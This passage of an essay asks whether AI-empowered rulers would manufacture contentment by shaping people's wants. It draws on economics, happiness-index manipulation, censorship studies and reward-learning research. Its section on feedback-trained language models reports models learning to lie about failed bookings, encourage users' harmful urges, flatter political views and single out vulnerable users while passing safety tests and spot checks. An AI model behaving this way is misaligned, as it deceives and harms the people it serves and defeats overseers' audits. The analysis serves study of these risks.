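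He gave figures in a follow-up, *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, people with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if others gave them 1% of all wealth. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Supporting people would take so little of the rulers' wealth that they would gain almost nothing by training people to want less.

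Alexander's figures show that rulers could afford to provide for their people, but not that they would. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them very little. Rulers who no longer needed their people could leave the gap of 30 open at no cost.

So the sceptic has an answer for either kind of ruler. Those who care about their people can easily afford to meet their wants, and those who don't care have no reason to make anyone content by any method. Deliberate manufactured contentment seems to need rulers who care whether people are satisfied, but not enough to pay a trivial bill. (AI systems might also change people's wants without anyone intending it, in which case the rulers' motives would matter less.)

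This is a good argument about food, housing and medicine. It assumes, however, that everything people want becomes cheap.

### Wants that stay expensive

When some goods get cheaper, others become relatively more expensive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests that advanced AI might make housing, energy and food more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour. It expects scarcity, in the economist's sense of goods having a price above zero, to last indefinitely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of carrying out tasks will fall towards zero while the relative price of status and human connection rises. People already pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them, and proof that a human took part might itself become a luxury.

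The economist Fred Hirsch described the general problem in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. He argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. These are "positional" goods, which people value because they are scarce. For example, even if robots built every subject a large house, only one household could have the largest house in the street.

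These goods won't necessarily become more expensive in absolute terms. The theoretical model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) implies that automation raises the rents on scarce assets only if it still frees real resources after people consume more in response to lower prices. In the AI scenario, the rulers also decide how much everyone has to spend, so they could keep the price of a seaside house down by keeping everyone's allowance small. That wouldn't help the woman who wants one, because there still wouldn't be enough coast for everyone who does.

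Alexander concedes that it might bother some people if a neighbour always had a bigger moon. He replies that wealth is only one source of status, and that Jeff Bezos, Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton each have a different kind. Rulers could apply this idea by creating thousands of games, prizes and clubs, so that far more people could come first in something. But this would work only for people who care about the new contests. A woman who wants to be an admired surgeon would gain little from ranking high in a game unless she came to want that instead, so rulers would again have to change what people want.

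Rulers could also share out some scarce things more evenly. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) criticises a forecast in which rich people buy up other people's claims to galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass that is rich by today's standards. It objects that somebody has to decide to make the claims tradable. Somebody also has to decide to make seaside houses tradable, and rulers could instead allocate them by lottery or in turns. This would reduce resentment without changing anyone's wants, though the rulers might have to give up some of their own houses.

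### The want for self-rule

Some people want a share in deciding how their society is run, including the power to remove those in charge. However rich the rulers become, they can't meet this want without ceasing to rule, at least in the sense that matters here.

Adding this to the cost model changes what the rulers should do. Suppose the gap of 30 consists of 20 units of ordinary goods, 6 of status and scarce places, and 4 of self-rule. The prices are again invented.

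| Kind of want | Gap | Price of meeting it, per unit | Price of shaping it, per unit | Cheapest way to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | Meet it, for 2 |
| Status and scarce places | 6 | 5 | 1 | Shape it, for 6 |
| Self-rule | 4 | None the rulers would pay | 1 | Shape it, for 4 |

The rulers would spend 12 in all, compared with 30 if they shaped every want. Shaping every want was the cheapest policy when ordinary goods cost 2 a unit. Once goods are abundant, therefore, the rulers gain nothing by teaching people to enjoy plain food and small flats, but they have as much reason as before to teach them not to care about politics.

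Hadshar describes a society that fits this pattern. Elections continue in the United States, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Voters accept this arrangement because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape people's ideological commitments. People get the goods they want and gradually lose interest in the decisions they no longer make.

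The rulers might instead leave the last 4 units unmet and put up with some grumbling. Whether that is safe depends on how much leverage people still have. Someone who can't have a house by the sea is merely disappointed, but someone who wants self-rule may try to take power from the rulers. The sceptic overlooks that rulers who fear this have a reason to remove the want for self-rule even if they don't care how anybody feels. They would lose that reason if they were certain nobody could ever threaten them, but people in power are seldom that certain, and a rival within the ruling group might appeal to a discontented public.

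A third option is deception. Rulers can hold elections that change nothing and let people believe they govern themselves. They then feel satisfied, although they still want self-government and don't have it. This may well be easier than changing what people value, and many governments already do it.

### When the promise is a number

The discussion so far has assumed that the rulers must make people satisfied. But if they promised a certain level of reported happiness, they could keep that promise by producing the right number, even if people were not satisfied.

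Frey and Stutzer argue against making national happiness an official target because politicians don't simply try to make people happy. They don't object to measuring happiness, and think surveys capture it well enough for many purposes. In their model, politicians who might lose the next election pursue votes. Otherwise, they pursue G(H, P, I), where H is the happiness they think they bring people, P is what they gain privately from office, and I is their ideological goals. In the AI scenario, the rulers need no votes, so only G matters, and only their own inclinations determine how much weight H gets.

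An official target makes this worse by giving governments a reason to interfere with the measurement. Frey and Stutzer cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Governments have removed the long-term unemployed from the unemployment figures. When countries had to keep budget deficits below 3% of national income to join Europe's monetary union, several used accounting tricks to qualify. Frey (2012), in *Happiness and Public Policies*, adds that Argentina reported 9.7% inflation when the real rate was about 24%. He expects governments to manipulate a happiness index even more, because it would be their main goal and nobody can check a feeling against an independent record.

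Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, list ways to raise such an index without improving anyone's life:

- Use the media to put people in a better mood.
- Ask the questions in an order that produces higher scores.
- Leave out prisoners and include tourists.
- Chase up people who haven't replied only if they are likely to be happy.
- Delete very low answers as insincere, or make up high ones.
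- Switch to another index that looks better.

Citizens can distort the results too. Once the number matters politically, opponents of the government have a reason to understate their happiness, and supporters have a reason to exaggerate it.

All the examples of cheating in these papers come from economic statistics, so the claim about happiness indices rests on analogy. The analogy is close, but most of the listed tricks only falsify the result. Rulers who can invent survey answers don't need to make people content, and inventing answers would take far fewer resources than meeting people's wants or changing them.

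If an independent auditor checked a satisfaction survey's sample, questions and arithmetic, rulers could raise the score only by improving people's lives or by changing how people felt about their lives. People who had come to expect less would truthfully report that they were satisfied. So by ruling out the easiest ways to cheat, an audit meant to keep rulers honest could make preference shaping more attractive to them.

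Frey and Stutzer also consider how a happiness target would treat people who adapt easily. They ask whether, when two people suffer the same injury in a car accident, a court should award less to the one who will get used to it sooner. Materialists suffer more from taxation, so a government maximising happiness might exempt them and tax people who can be happy with any standard of living. Frey and Stutzer use these cases to show that the target can't settle such questions by itself. But a ruler trying to hit the target cheaply could apply the same reasoning by raising a population that adapts quickly and then spending little on it.

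Frey's remedy is to have many competing indices, including some published by trade unions and environmental groups, and to read them alongside objective statistics. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, still gives the incentive to manipulate indicators as a reason not to make happiness the goal of policy. Competing indices would help in a democracy, where groups can collect their own data and independent newspapers can report it, but much less if the rulers owned the press and every system that could run a survey.

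### Why rulers might prefer a divided public

Huxley expected rulers with good techniques of persuasion to make people content. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to argue that such rulers might divide people instead.

In the model, an elite must choose between two policies in each period. Circumstances determine which one it prefers and can change unpredictably before the next period. The elite can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can pay to change public opinion, and the change persists, but moving many people costs disproportionately more than moving a few.

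Suppose that 80% of the public supports the policy the elite wants today. If circumstances change and the elite wants the opposite policy, it will have to win over another 30% of the public. If only 55% support today's policy, it will have to win over just 5%. In Kunievsky's simulations, the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift, so the larger campaign costs 36 times as much as the smaller one. An evenly split public therefore makes it cheaper for the elite to change policy later. Kunievsky proves that a single elite will either leave opinion alone or move it towards an even split. He thinks AI matters here because it makes persuasion cheaper, which brings the split about faster.

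The result changes if two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. An even split is then risky for whoever holds office, because the rival can cheaply reverse the policy next time. If the rival would pay to shift opinion by 20 points but no more, a leader can make reversal unprofitable by leaving support at 70%. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock", and it gives each elite a reason to build consensus. But as persuasion gets cheaper, the majority needed to deter a rival gets larger. In the long-run simulations, very cheap persuasion brings back the even split, because neither elite can deter the other.

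Kunievsky and Huxley reach different conclusions because their rulers have different problems. Huxley's Controllers always want stability and ask nobody's consent, so they can fix people's wants for life. Kunievsky's elite may want something different next year and will need a majority for it, so it benefits from a public it can easily move in either direction. The two outcomes could also occur together. Kunievsky's model covers opinions about a policy, not satisfaction with life, and a nation could split evenly over a trade treaty while nearly everyone in it was content. Kunievsky also leaves out the harms of division, such as political violence, which would matter to rulers who had promised a happy population.

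The idea of insurance applies to wants as well as opinions. Rulers who don't know what will be cheap to supply in twenty years would do better with people whose tastes they can redirect than with people conditioned for life, because a lifelong taste is hard to reverse in adults. They might therefore prefer shallow wants that a companion can adjust from month to month. Huxley's planners taught the lower castes to love the countryside and later decided this was a mistake.

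### Ruling by managing information

Evidence suggests that recent dictators mostly don't try to change what people want. In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) argue that many now stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent, rather than by force or ideology.

Guriev and Treisman's 2018 draft of *Informational Autocrats* models the reasoning as a game. A ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small elite knows which, but the public has to guess from its living standards and what it hears. If the public decides he is incompetent, it overthrows him. The elite can try to warn people, but the ruler can censor the warnings or bribe the elite to keep quiet. He can also put out propaganda that blames hard times on events abroad. Censorship, bribes and propaganda all use money that could have raised living standards, so if he spends too much on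 them, people become poorer and more suspicious.

Whether a ruler gains by managing information depends on the size of the informed elite and on how closely the public follows politics. In poor countries with few educated people, repression takes fewer resources. Highly developed countries usually have too many informed people to bribe or censor. Countries between these extremes may end up with either democracy or a ruler who manages information.

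The published version of *Informational Autocrats* (2019) supports the theory with data on leaders who held power in non-democracies for at least five years. Among those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of leaders who took office in the 1970s to 16% of those who did so in the 2000s. Surveys also show the gap in knowledge that the theory predicts. Highly educated people are more critical of the government than others are in authoritarian states, but more approving in democracies.

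These figures give some support to Huxley's prediction that rulers would move from force to suggestion, though Guriev and Treisman think that education, human rights campaigns and international ties also contributed to the change. But the newer autocrats use a different kind of suggestion from the one Huxley expected. According to Guriev and Treisman, Hitler and Stalin tried to reshape people's goals and values, while the newer autocrats try only to persuade people that the government is doing well. Their subjects still want good jobs and public services, and the rulers claim to be providing them. Most rulers will probably mislead people about what they are getting if that is easier than changing what they want.

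AI could change that calculation. Anyone who knows the truth and can publish it can expose a deception, and deceiving people is harder when they can see the facts for themselves, such as an empty shop or a closed university. Rulers don't need to convince people that a university is open if those people no longer want to study. But rulers who had replaced most officials and experts with AI would have a much smaller informed elite to silence, which would make deception easier too.

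Both theories describe rulers who still need something from the public. Kunievsky's elite needs a majority, and Guriev and Treisman's dictator has to avoid a revolt. Rulers without such needs could ignore public opinion. They would have more reason to influence it earlier, while voters could still remove them and soldiers could still refuse orders. Weakening the desire for self-rule would help them most then, because people who no longer cared about having a say would be less likely to resist losing it.

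## How a system rewarded for satisfying people learns to change them

Rulers might change what people want without deciding to. Suppose a well-meaning ruler tells an AI companion to keep its user as satisfied as possible, and measures success by the ratings she gives it. The companion can raise her ratings by getting her what she wants or by leading her to want what it already gives her, and the ruler can't tell from the ratings which it did.

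Engineers train many such systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for each result, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. If influencing the user brings a higher reward, the system will do more of it, whether or not anyone intended it. A reward that a system can raise by changing the person it serves is called an influence incentive.

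Recommender systems, which choose the next video or song, already work somewhat like this. Companies reward them for what users do, such as clicking, buying or staying longer. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour often comes first and the preference follows. They are answering designers' common defence that such influences change only behaviour and leave everyone free to choose. Someone who watches a kind of video because it came up next may acquire a taste for it. She then watches more, and the system treats this as evidence of what she likes. The paper proposes a framework for studying this loop but doesn't measure how strong it is.

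### A model in which the person can change

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has no place for any of this, because it assumes that the standard for judging results never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process", has five parts:

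- a set of states *s*, the ways the world outside the person might be;
- a set of evaluations *θ*, the ways the person might judge what happens;
- a set of actions *a* that the system can take;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state and next evaluation, given the current state, evaluation and action;
- a reward R(θ; s, a, s′), the score that a person with evaluation θ gives to action *a* when it takes the world from *s* to *s′*.

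The transition rule is the important addition. When a companion recommends a serial to a woman who hopes to study, the recommendation may change both how she spends the evening and how much she wants to study tomorrow.

The evaluation θ includes beliefs and moods as well as wants, because the methods engineers use to learn what people want from their ratings can't reliably separate the three. So a system can also change θ by lying to someone, which may leave her wants unchanged.

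### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By Bob's natural standards, a step with conspiracy content scores −100 and a step without it scores +10. One exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist. By his new standards, each further step with the content scores +100 and a step without it scores −100. If the system stops showing him the content, he returns to his natural standards.

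Suppose the system has to maximise the total of Bob's scores, each given by the standards he holds at that step.

| Steps counted | Total if the system always influences Bob | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 |

Over H steps, the system earns 100H − 200 if it influences Bob and 10H if it leaves him alone. Influence earns more whenever the system's horizon, the number of steps it counts, is greater than two, because Bob objects strongly to the first step but not to later ones.

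Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward:

R(θ₀; s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(θ₁; s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(θ₂; s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The obvious repair is to judge every step by the standards the person had at the start, which gives the initial reward:

R(θ₀; s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(θ₀; s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(θ₀; s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The two formulas differ only in the subscripts on θ. Under the second, five steps of conspiracy content score −500 and leaving Bob alone scores 50, so the system leaves him alone. But if engineers first measured Bob's standards when he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him the content. If he recovered, it would convert him again over his objections. Measuring his standards again every year might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

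The woman with ten wants shows the same pattern over a longer period. Heathwood's sum, added up year by year, gives a real-time reward. By that measure, replacing her old wants takes five years to make up for each year in which they go unmet, so a system with a long enough horizon would replace them. A cleverer system would keep meeting the old wants until they faded, avoiding most of the loss.

Replacement scores −2 every year by her original wants and never catches up, so the initial reward protects her. It doesn't protect her daughter if the system first measures the daughter's wants at fifteen, after years with the rulers' tutors.

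### Why a longer or shorter horizon doesn't solve the problem

Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of standards and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average score per step would be higher after the change than the best average available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always make the change. The reward lost in changing her is finite, however large, while the gain recurs at every step.

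This suggests giving systems short horizons, since a system that counts only the next two steps can't benefit from a ten-year campaign. But a designer who does this to prevent slow persuasion may get more tricks that work immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later. A recommender with a short horizon will serve it and one with a longer horizon may not, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

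The argument that there is no problem, because Bob's total of 300 means he may be better off as a conspiracy theorist, assumes that the natural Bob's −100 and the converted Bob's +100 are on the same scale. Either of them could also exaggerate. If the natural Bob foresaw his conversion, he could score the first exposure at −1,000, which would protect him from any system that counted twelve steps or fewer. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores to cancel this, and there is no obvious point at which they would stop.

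Carroll and colleagues also describe a case with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges, and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer but disapprove of the system that converted Bob. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, the difference must come from a judgement about which standards deserve respect. Philosophers who disagree about adaptive preferences disagree about that judgement, and a programmer who writes a reward makes it too, perhaps without noticing.

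### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose and test them on Bob, Diana and several others. One of these is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it unless an AI assistant encourages him, in which case he becomes a poet and hates it.

| Objective | Standards that count | Bob, starting with natural standards | Derek, starting with his ambition |
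|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influence him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence on them allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
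| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Derek's case shows that a system can change a person even when it uses the initial reward, which scores every outcome by his original standards. Derek's original standards favour poetry, so the system makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though every step scores −10 by his new standards.

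A system trained on final reward has the most freedom to change what a person wants, because it is judged only by the preferences the person has at the end. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction does better by soothing her worries about health than by encouraging her to eat well, so Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it, though the match depends on simplifying assumptions.

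Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone. ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, permits a policy only if it does at least as well as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it rejects any policy if another does better by some of those standards and worse by none. But both objectives are so cautious that they also leave Diana on her couch, and in many settings ParetoUD would allow the system only to do nothing. A tutor that may not alter how a child's standards develop can hardly teach her to enjoy anything difficult.

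Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks bad influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. Their examples are tiny, and they chose the scores themselves. One counterexample shows that an objective isn't safe in every case, but we can't infer much from it about how often the objective would fail in practice.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

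An influence incentive also has no effect until training produces behaviour that exploits it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would do this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round they collected conversations, trained the model towards those with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, and started again with the new version.

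They had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. The Llama model learned something objectionable in each kind:

- **Therapy:** users described an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated the model well if it supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
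- **Advice:** users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- **Politics:** users revealed their opinions through their questions. It learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, but not all of them are examples of changing what people want. In therapy and politics, the model mostly flattered wants and opinions that users already had. The advice setting is closer to changing wants, because the model steered undecided people towards the choice that would later bring it better ratings. But Williams and colleagues had arranged for users who took the harmful step to have a good time, which they admit was unrealistic.

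The booking setting comes closest to manufactured contentment. A user wants a flight to New York that the model can't book. Instead of disclosing this, it responds with a question about whether she is sure she wants to go in such weather. If she loses interest, she no longer has an unmet want or a reason to complain. Unlike La Fontaine's fox, who talked himself out of wanting the grapes, she would have been talked out of the trip by the model.

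Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback. In the therapy setting, they made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win good ratings from them. The model learned to recognise these users from background details, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot, and encouraged their harmful urges while giving everyone else proper advice. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk about the experiments, describes one such user, Pedro, whose record in the AI's memory mentions a methamphetamine addiction. A ruler who checked a random sample of conversations would probably find the chatbot kind and sensible.

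The remedies tested worked only in part. Adding standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Those tests were also unreliable. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for flattery and toxic language, and models trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from it.

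Williams and colleagues then had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model began dissuading users from travelling, which the filter caught less reliably. An honest audit of a happiness survey could similarly push rulers towards shaping people's preferences.

When Williams and colleagues let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its answers, but a ruler who read it to check the system's motives might find it reassuring.

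These experiments are two years old, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters, which was small even compared with the leading systems of 2024. No real person took part. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, except when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. So the experiments didn't test the slow influence that Carroll's mathematics makes most worrying. Williams and colleagues expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective. That seems likely, though better methods might also make systems better at giving people what they ask for.

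Williams and colleagues cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) reports that over time people sought more AI companionship but enjoyed it less. She argues that training on short-term preferences may be part of the cause. If so, rulers who tried to make a population happy by rewarding a system for ratings or use might produce something closer to Parfit's addictive drug than to contentment.

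### Limiting how far a system may move someone

If every reward has flaws, designers could keep an imperfect one and restrict what the system may do to earn it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) take this approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They accept that any system used for long will affect what its users want, and propose limits on how large that effect may be.

Their limits need a baseline, which is some other way of treating the person, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. At each step *t*, one estimates the wants she would have under the system and under the baseline, and measures the distance Δ(t) between them. The system must then satisfy two conditions:

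Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is a budget for total influence up to a final step T, and δ_max is meant to limit how fast that influence happens.

Suppose a companion replaces one of the mother's ten wants each year for six years, and that she would have kept all ten under the baseline. If each replaced want counts as one unit, the gap grows from 1 after the first year to 6 after the sixth, and its running total is 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21. The companion would exceed a budget of 10 for the running total in the fifth year and a cap of 2 on the gap in the third.

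The second condition limits how far she may be from the baseline at any time, whereas Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit how fast she moves. To limit speed, it would have to cap the change in that distance from one year to the next. If that cap were 2, only the budget would stop a companion that replaced one want a year.

Kanwal and Tran propose other conditions too, but thorough rulers could meet several of them. One requires that a person's different kinds of wants don't conflict, and complete conditioning removes the conflict. Another requires that she look back at the end and endorse what happened, which a fully contented subject would do. A third forbids the system from making her factual beliefs less accurate, and rulers who were open about their methods might meet it. The limits on influence are more promising because thoroughness doesn't help rulers meet them, since the gap grows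 as the companion remakes her more completely.

The gap would be hard to measure because nobody can observe the wants she would have had. Researchers would have to estimate them, perhaps from similar people who didn't use the system. Averages could also hide large changes in a few people. If a system replaced six wants in each of 2% of the population and none in anyone else, the average gap would be only 0.12.

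Franklin and colleagues suggest that limits could also come from people's own views about how their wants should change. They distinguish meta-preferences, about what wants to have, from preference-change preferences, about how one comes to have them. A woman might be happy to lose interest in politics through boredom but still object to a companion that wore her interest away. If she said so in advance, designers could constrain the companion accordingly. Carroll's model cannot directly express such an objection, because it scores what the system does and not the change from one set of standards to another. Preference-change preferences can also change, so someone would have to record them before the companion began its work.

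### Who sets the limits

Kanwal and Tran don't set the budget, the cap or the baseline, which they treat as value judgements that somebody must make. They expect designers and institutions to govern how a system interacts with people. That is reasonable advice for a regulated company, but the rulers of a powerless population would employ the designers and control the institutions.

Rulers could evade the limits without breaking them by resetting the baseline each year to whatever the mother then wanted. The gap would never exceed 1 and the total after six years would be 6, so the companion could replace all six wants while staying within the cap of 2 and the budget of 10. For the daughter, rulers could name their own curriculum as the baseline, and the gap would be zero from the start.

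ParetoUD depends on a baseline in the same way. When people live on what the rulers' systems supply, they get nothing if the system does not act. All ten of the mother's wants would then be unmet, which scores −10 by her original standards, while replacement scores −2. Replacement is also much better by her new standards, so it passes the test of being no worse than inaction. The second part of ParetoUD should then reject it, because supplying both the old goods and the new ones would be better by her original standards and no worse by her new ones. But the system can choose to supply both only if the rulers have included that among its options.

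Limits would still be useful to rulers who sincerely wanted to provide for people and feared their systems would drift into changing those people instead. Such rulers also have a selfish reason for caution, because they consult AI advisers too, and an adviser rewarded for their approval has the same incentive to change what the rulers want.

Rulers without those scruples would need someone else to hold them to a limit, and the best time to arrange this would be while voters and soldiers still had leverage. A law could fix the baseline and the budget and let an independent body inspect the systems. The inspectors would also need access to people the systems had not reached, and the rulers would have to keep the systems away from those people. Without that comparison, inspectors could record what everyone wanted but would struggle to tell how much of it the systems had caused.

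## What control of the press and schools has done to attitudes

Economists and political scientists have used a few accidents of history to estimate how control of the press and schools affects attitudes. West German television signals faded out before they reached Dresden, China introduced new schoolbooks in some provinces years before others, and a border separated East and West Germans for over forty years. These accidents allow the kind of comparison that inspectors of AI systems would need.

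Studies of press and school control can show changed beliefs, changed wants or distraction. Suppose rulers close the universities and a young woman doesn't complain. She may wrongly believe they are still open, she may no longer want to study, or she may still want to but be too absorbed in a television serial to think about it. Accurate news would correct the false belief, and losing access to the serial would end the distraction, but neither would restore a lost want. Only the lost want makes her contentment manufactured in the strict sense, though rulers who only want to prevent complaints may not care about the difference.

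### A free way around the firewall

China blocks many foreign news sites with a filter called the Great Firewall. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing a free tool for getting around it for 18 months. The paper's subtitle is "1984 or Brave New World?", which a remark by the American critic Neil Postman at the start of the 2018 draft explains. Postman said that Orwell feared people who would ban books, whereas Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one. Students given the tool should start reading foreign news if the block is what stops them, but their reading should change little if they have no wish to see it.

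Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two universities. They set aside 331 who already used such tools and divided the other 1,476 at random. Of these, 313 received only the free tool, 650 received the tool and some encouragement to use it for news, and 513 received no tool. In all, 1,372 students completed the final survey, including some of the existing users. (Summaries of the study give different sample sizes because they count at different stages.)

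The encouragement lasted four months. Students first received newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from China's. They could then take four quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the answers within minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

The free tool alone had almost no effect on what news students read. Only 55% activated it, while 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Regular users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on Google, YouTube and social media, and almost no time on blocked news sites. Fear probably wasn't the main reason, since many students used the tool to look at pornography even though they knew it logged their browsing.

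The newsletters made little difference either, but the quizzes did. Students in the encouraged group who had activated the tool were soon reading the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, a little under half the 12.9 minutes averaged by the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States. They kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free period ended, 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew, while fewer than 1% of the students who had never had the tool bought it.

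Their opinions changed too. On scales from 0 to 10, the encouraged group rated the government's economic performance 1.25 points lower than other students did, and its political performance 1.31 points lower. They trusted the central government less and were more likely to think it important to live in a democracy. Among the other students, 21% planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share in the encouraged group was 13.5 percentage points higher. However, the encouraged group were no more likely to join protests. Some students without the tool also received the newsletters and quizzes, and their attitudes hardly changed, so the effect seems to come from the reading.

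Chen and Yang conclude that Chinese censorship works partly by blocking information and partly by leaving people with little wish to look for it. The second effect resembles the lifelong hatred of books in Huxley's Deltas, but four small payments were enough to overcome these students' indifference. They knew that China censored the news but underestimated how much foreign papers would add. This mistake largely explained their lack of interest, which faded as they learned more. Habit may also have played a part, since Chen and Yang could not fully separate its effect from that of learning. In *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang told the American Economic Association that growing up with a blocked internet could itself be a powerful cause of low demand.

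So some of the students' satisfaction with their government depended on not having looked at foreign news. This kind of contentment is easy to maintain but fragile. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving every student the free tool raised the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore wealth, by only 3 percentage points, but adding the encouragement brought the share to 98%. Chen and Yang think this is why China still needs the firewall, since without it foreign newspapers could advertise and create the demand themselves. Rulers who ran everyone's AI companion would be better protected, because the companion would be the one suggesting what to read.

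There are several reasons for caution. Most participants attended one of China's most liberal universities, and about a quarter of all participants dropped out before the final survey. The government would probably have reacted to a larger scheme. Reading foreign news also didn't make students more accurate about everything. Their forecasts for the Shanghai stock market turned out slightly too low, and their forecasts for American growth moved further from the truth. Chen and Yang measured satisfaction with the government, which can fall without making anyone less satisfied with life.

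### What new textbooks changed

Chen and Yang had also worked on *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a study of what the Chinese government teaches. Between 2004 and 2010, the government replaced the Politics textbooks for the last three years of school. Each province introduced the new books for pupils starting high school in a particular year, and those who had started a year earlier kept the old ones. In 2013, the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones. To allow for ordinary differences between age groups, they also looked at students of the same ages from provinces where everyone surveyed had used the same version.

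The education ministry had said openly that it wanted to give pupils "a correct worldview". The new books said that the government's authority came from the rule of law, distinguished "orderly" political participation under the Communist Party from disorderly participation, and warned that unregulated markets cause waste and inequality.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more than those who had used the old ones, and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were also more sceptical of unrestricted democracy and free markets. The shifts were partial. When students rated their trust in local government from 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 in both groups, but the share answering 4 was nearly 12 percentage points higher among those who had used the new books.

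Most of this is a change in belief. Whether officials take bribes is a question of fact, and views about democracy and markets combine preferences with beliefs about how they work. Questions about the environment, such as whether a student would give up income to protect it, came closer to measuring what students wanted. The new books encouraged "green" consumption, but students' attitudes moved in the opposite direction. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also values. The new books had no clear effect on students' sense of national identity or their political activity. Students who used the books were less likely to have bought stocks and bonds, which fits their greater distrust of markets.

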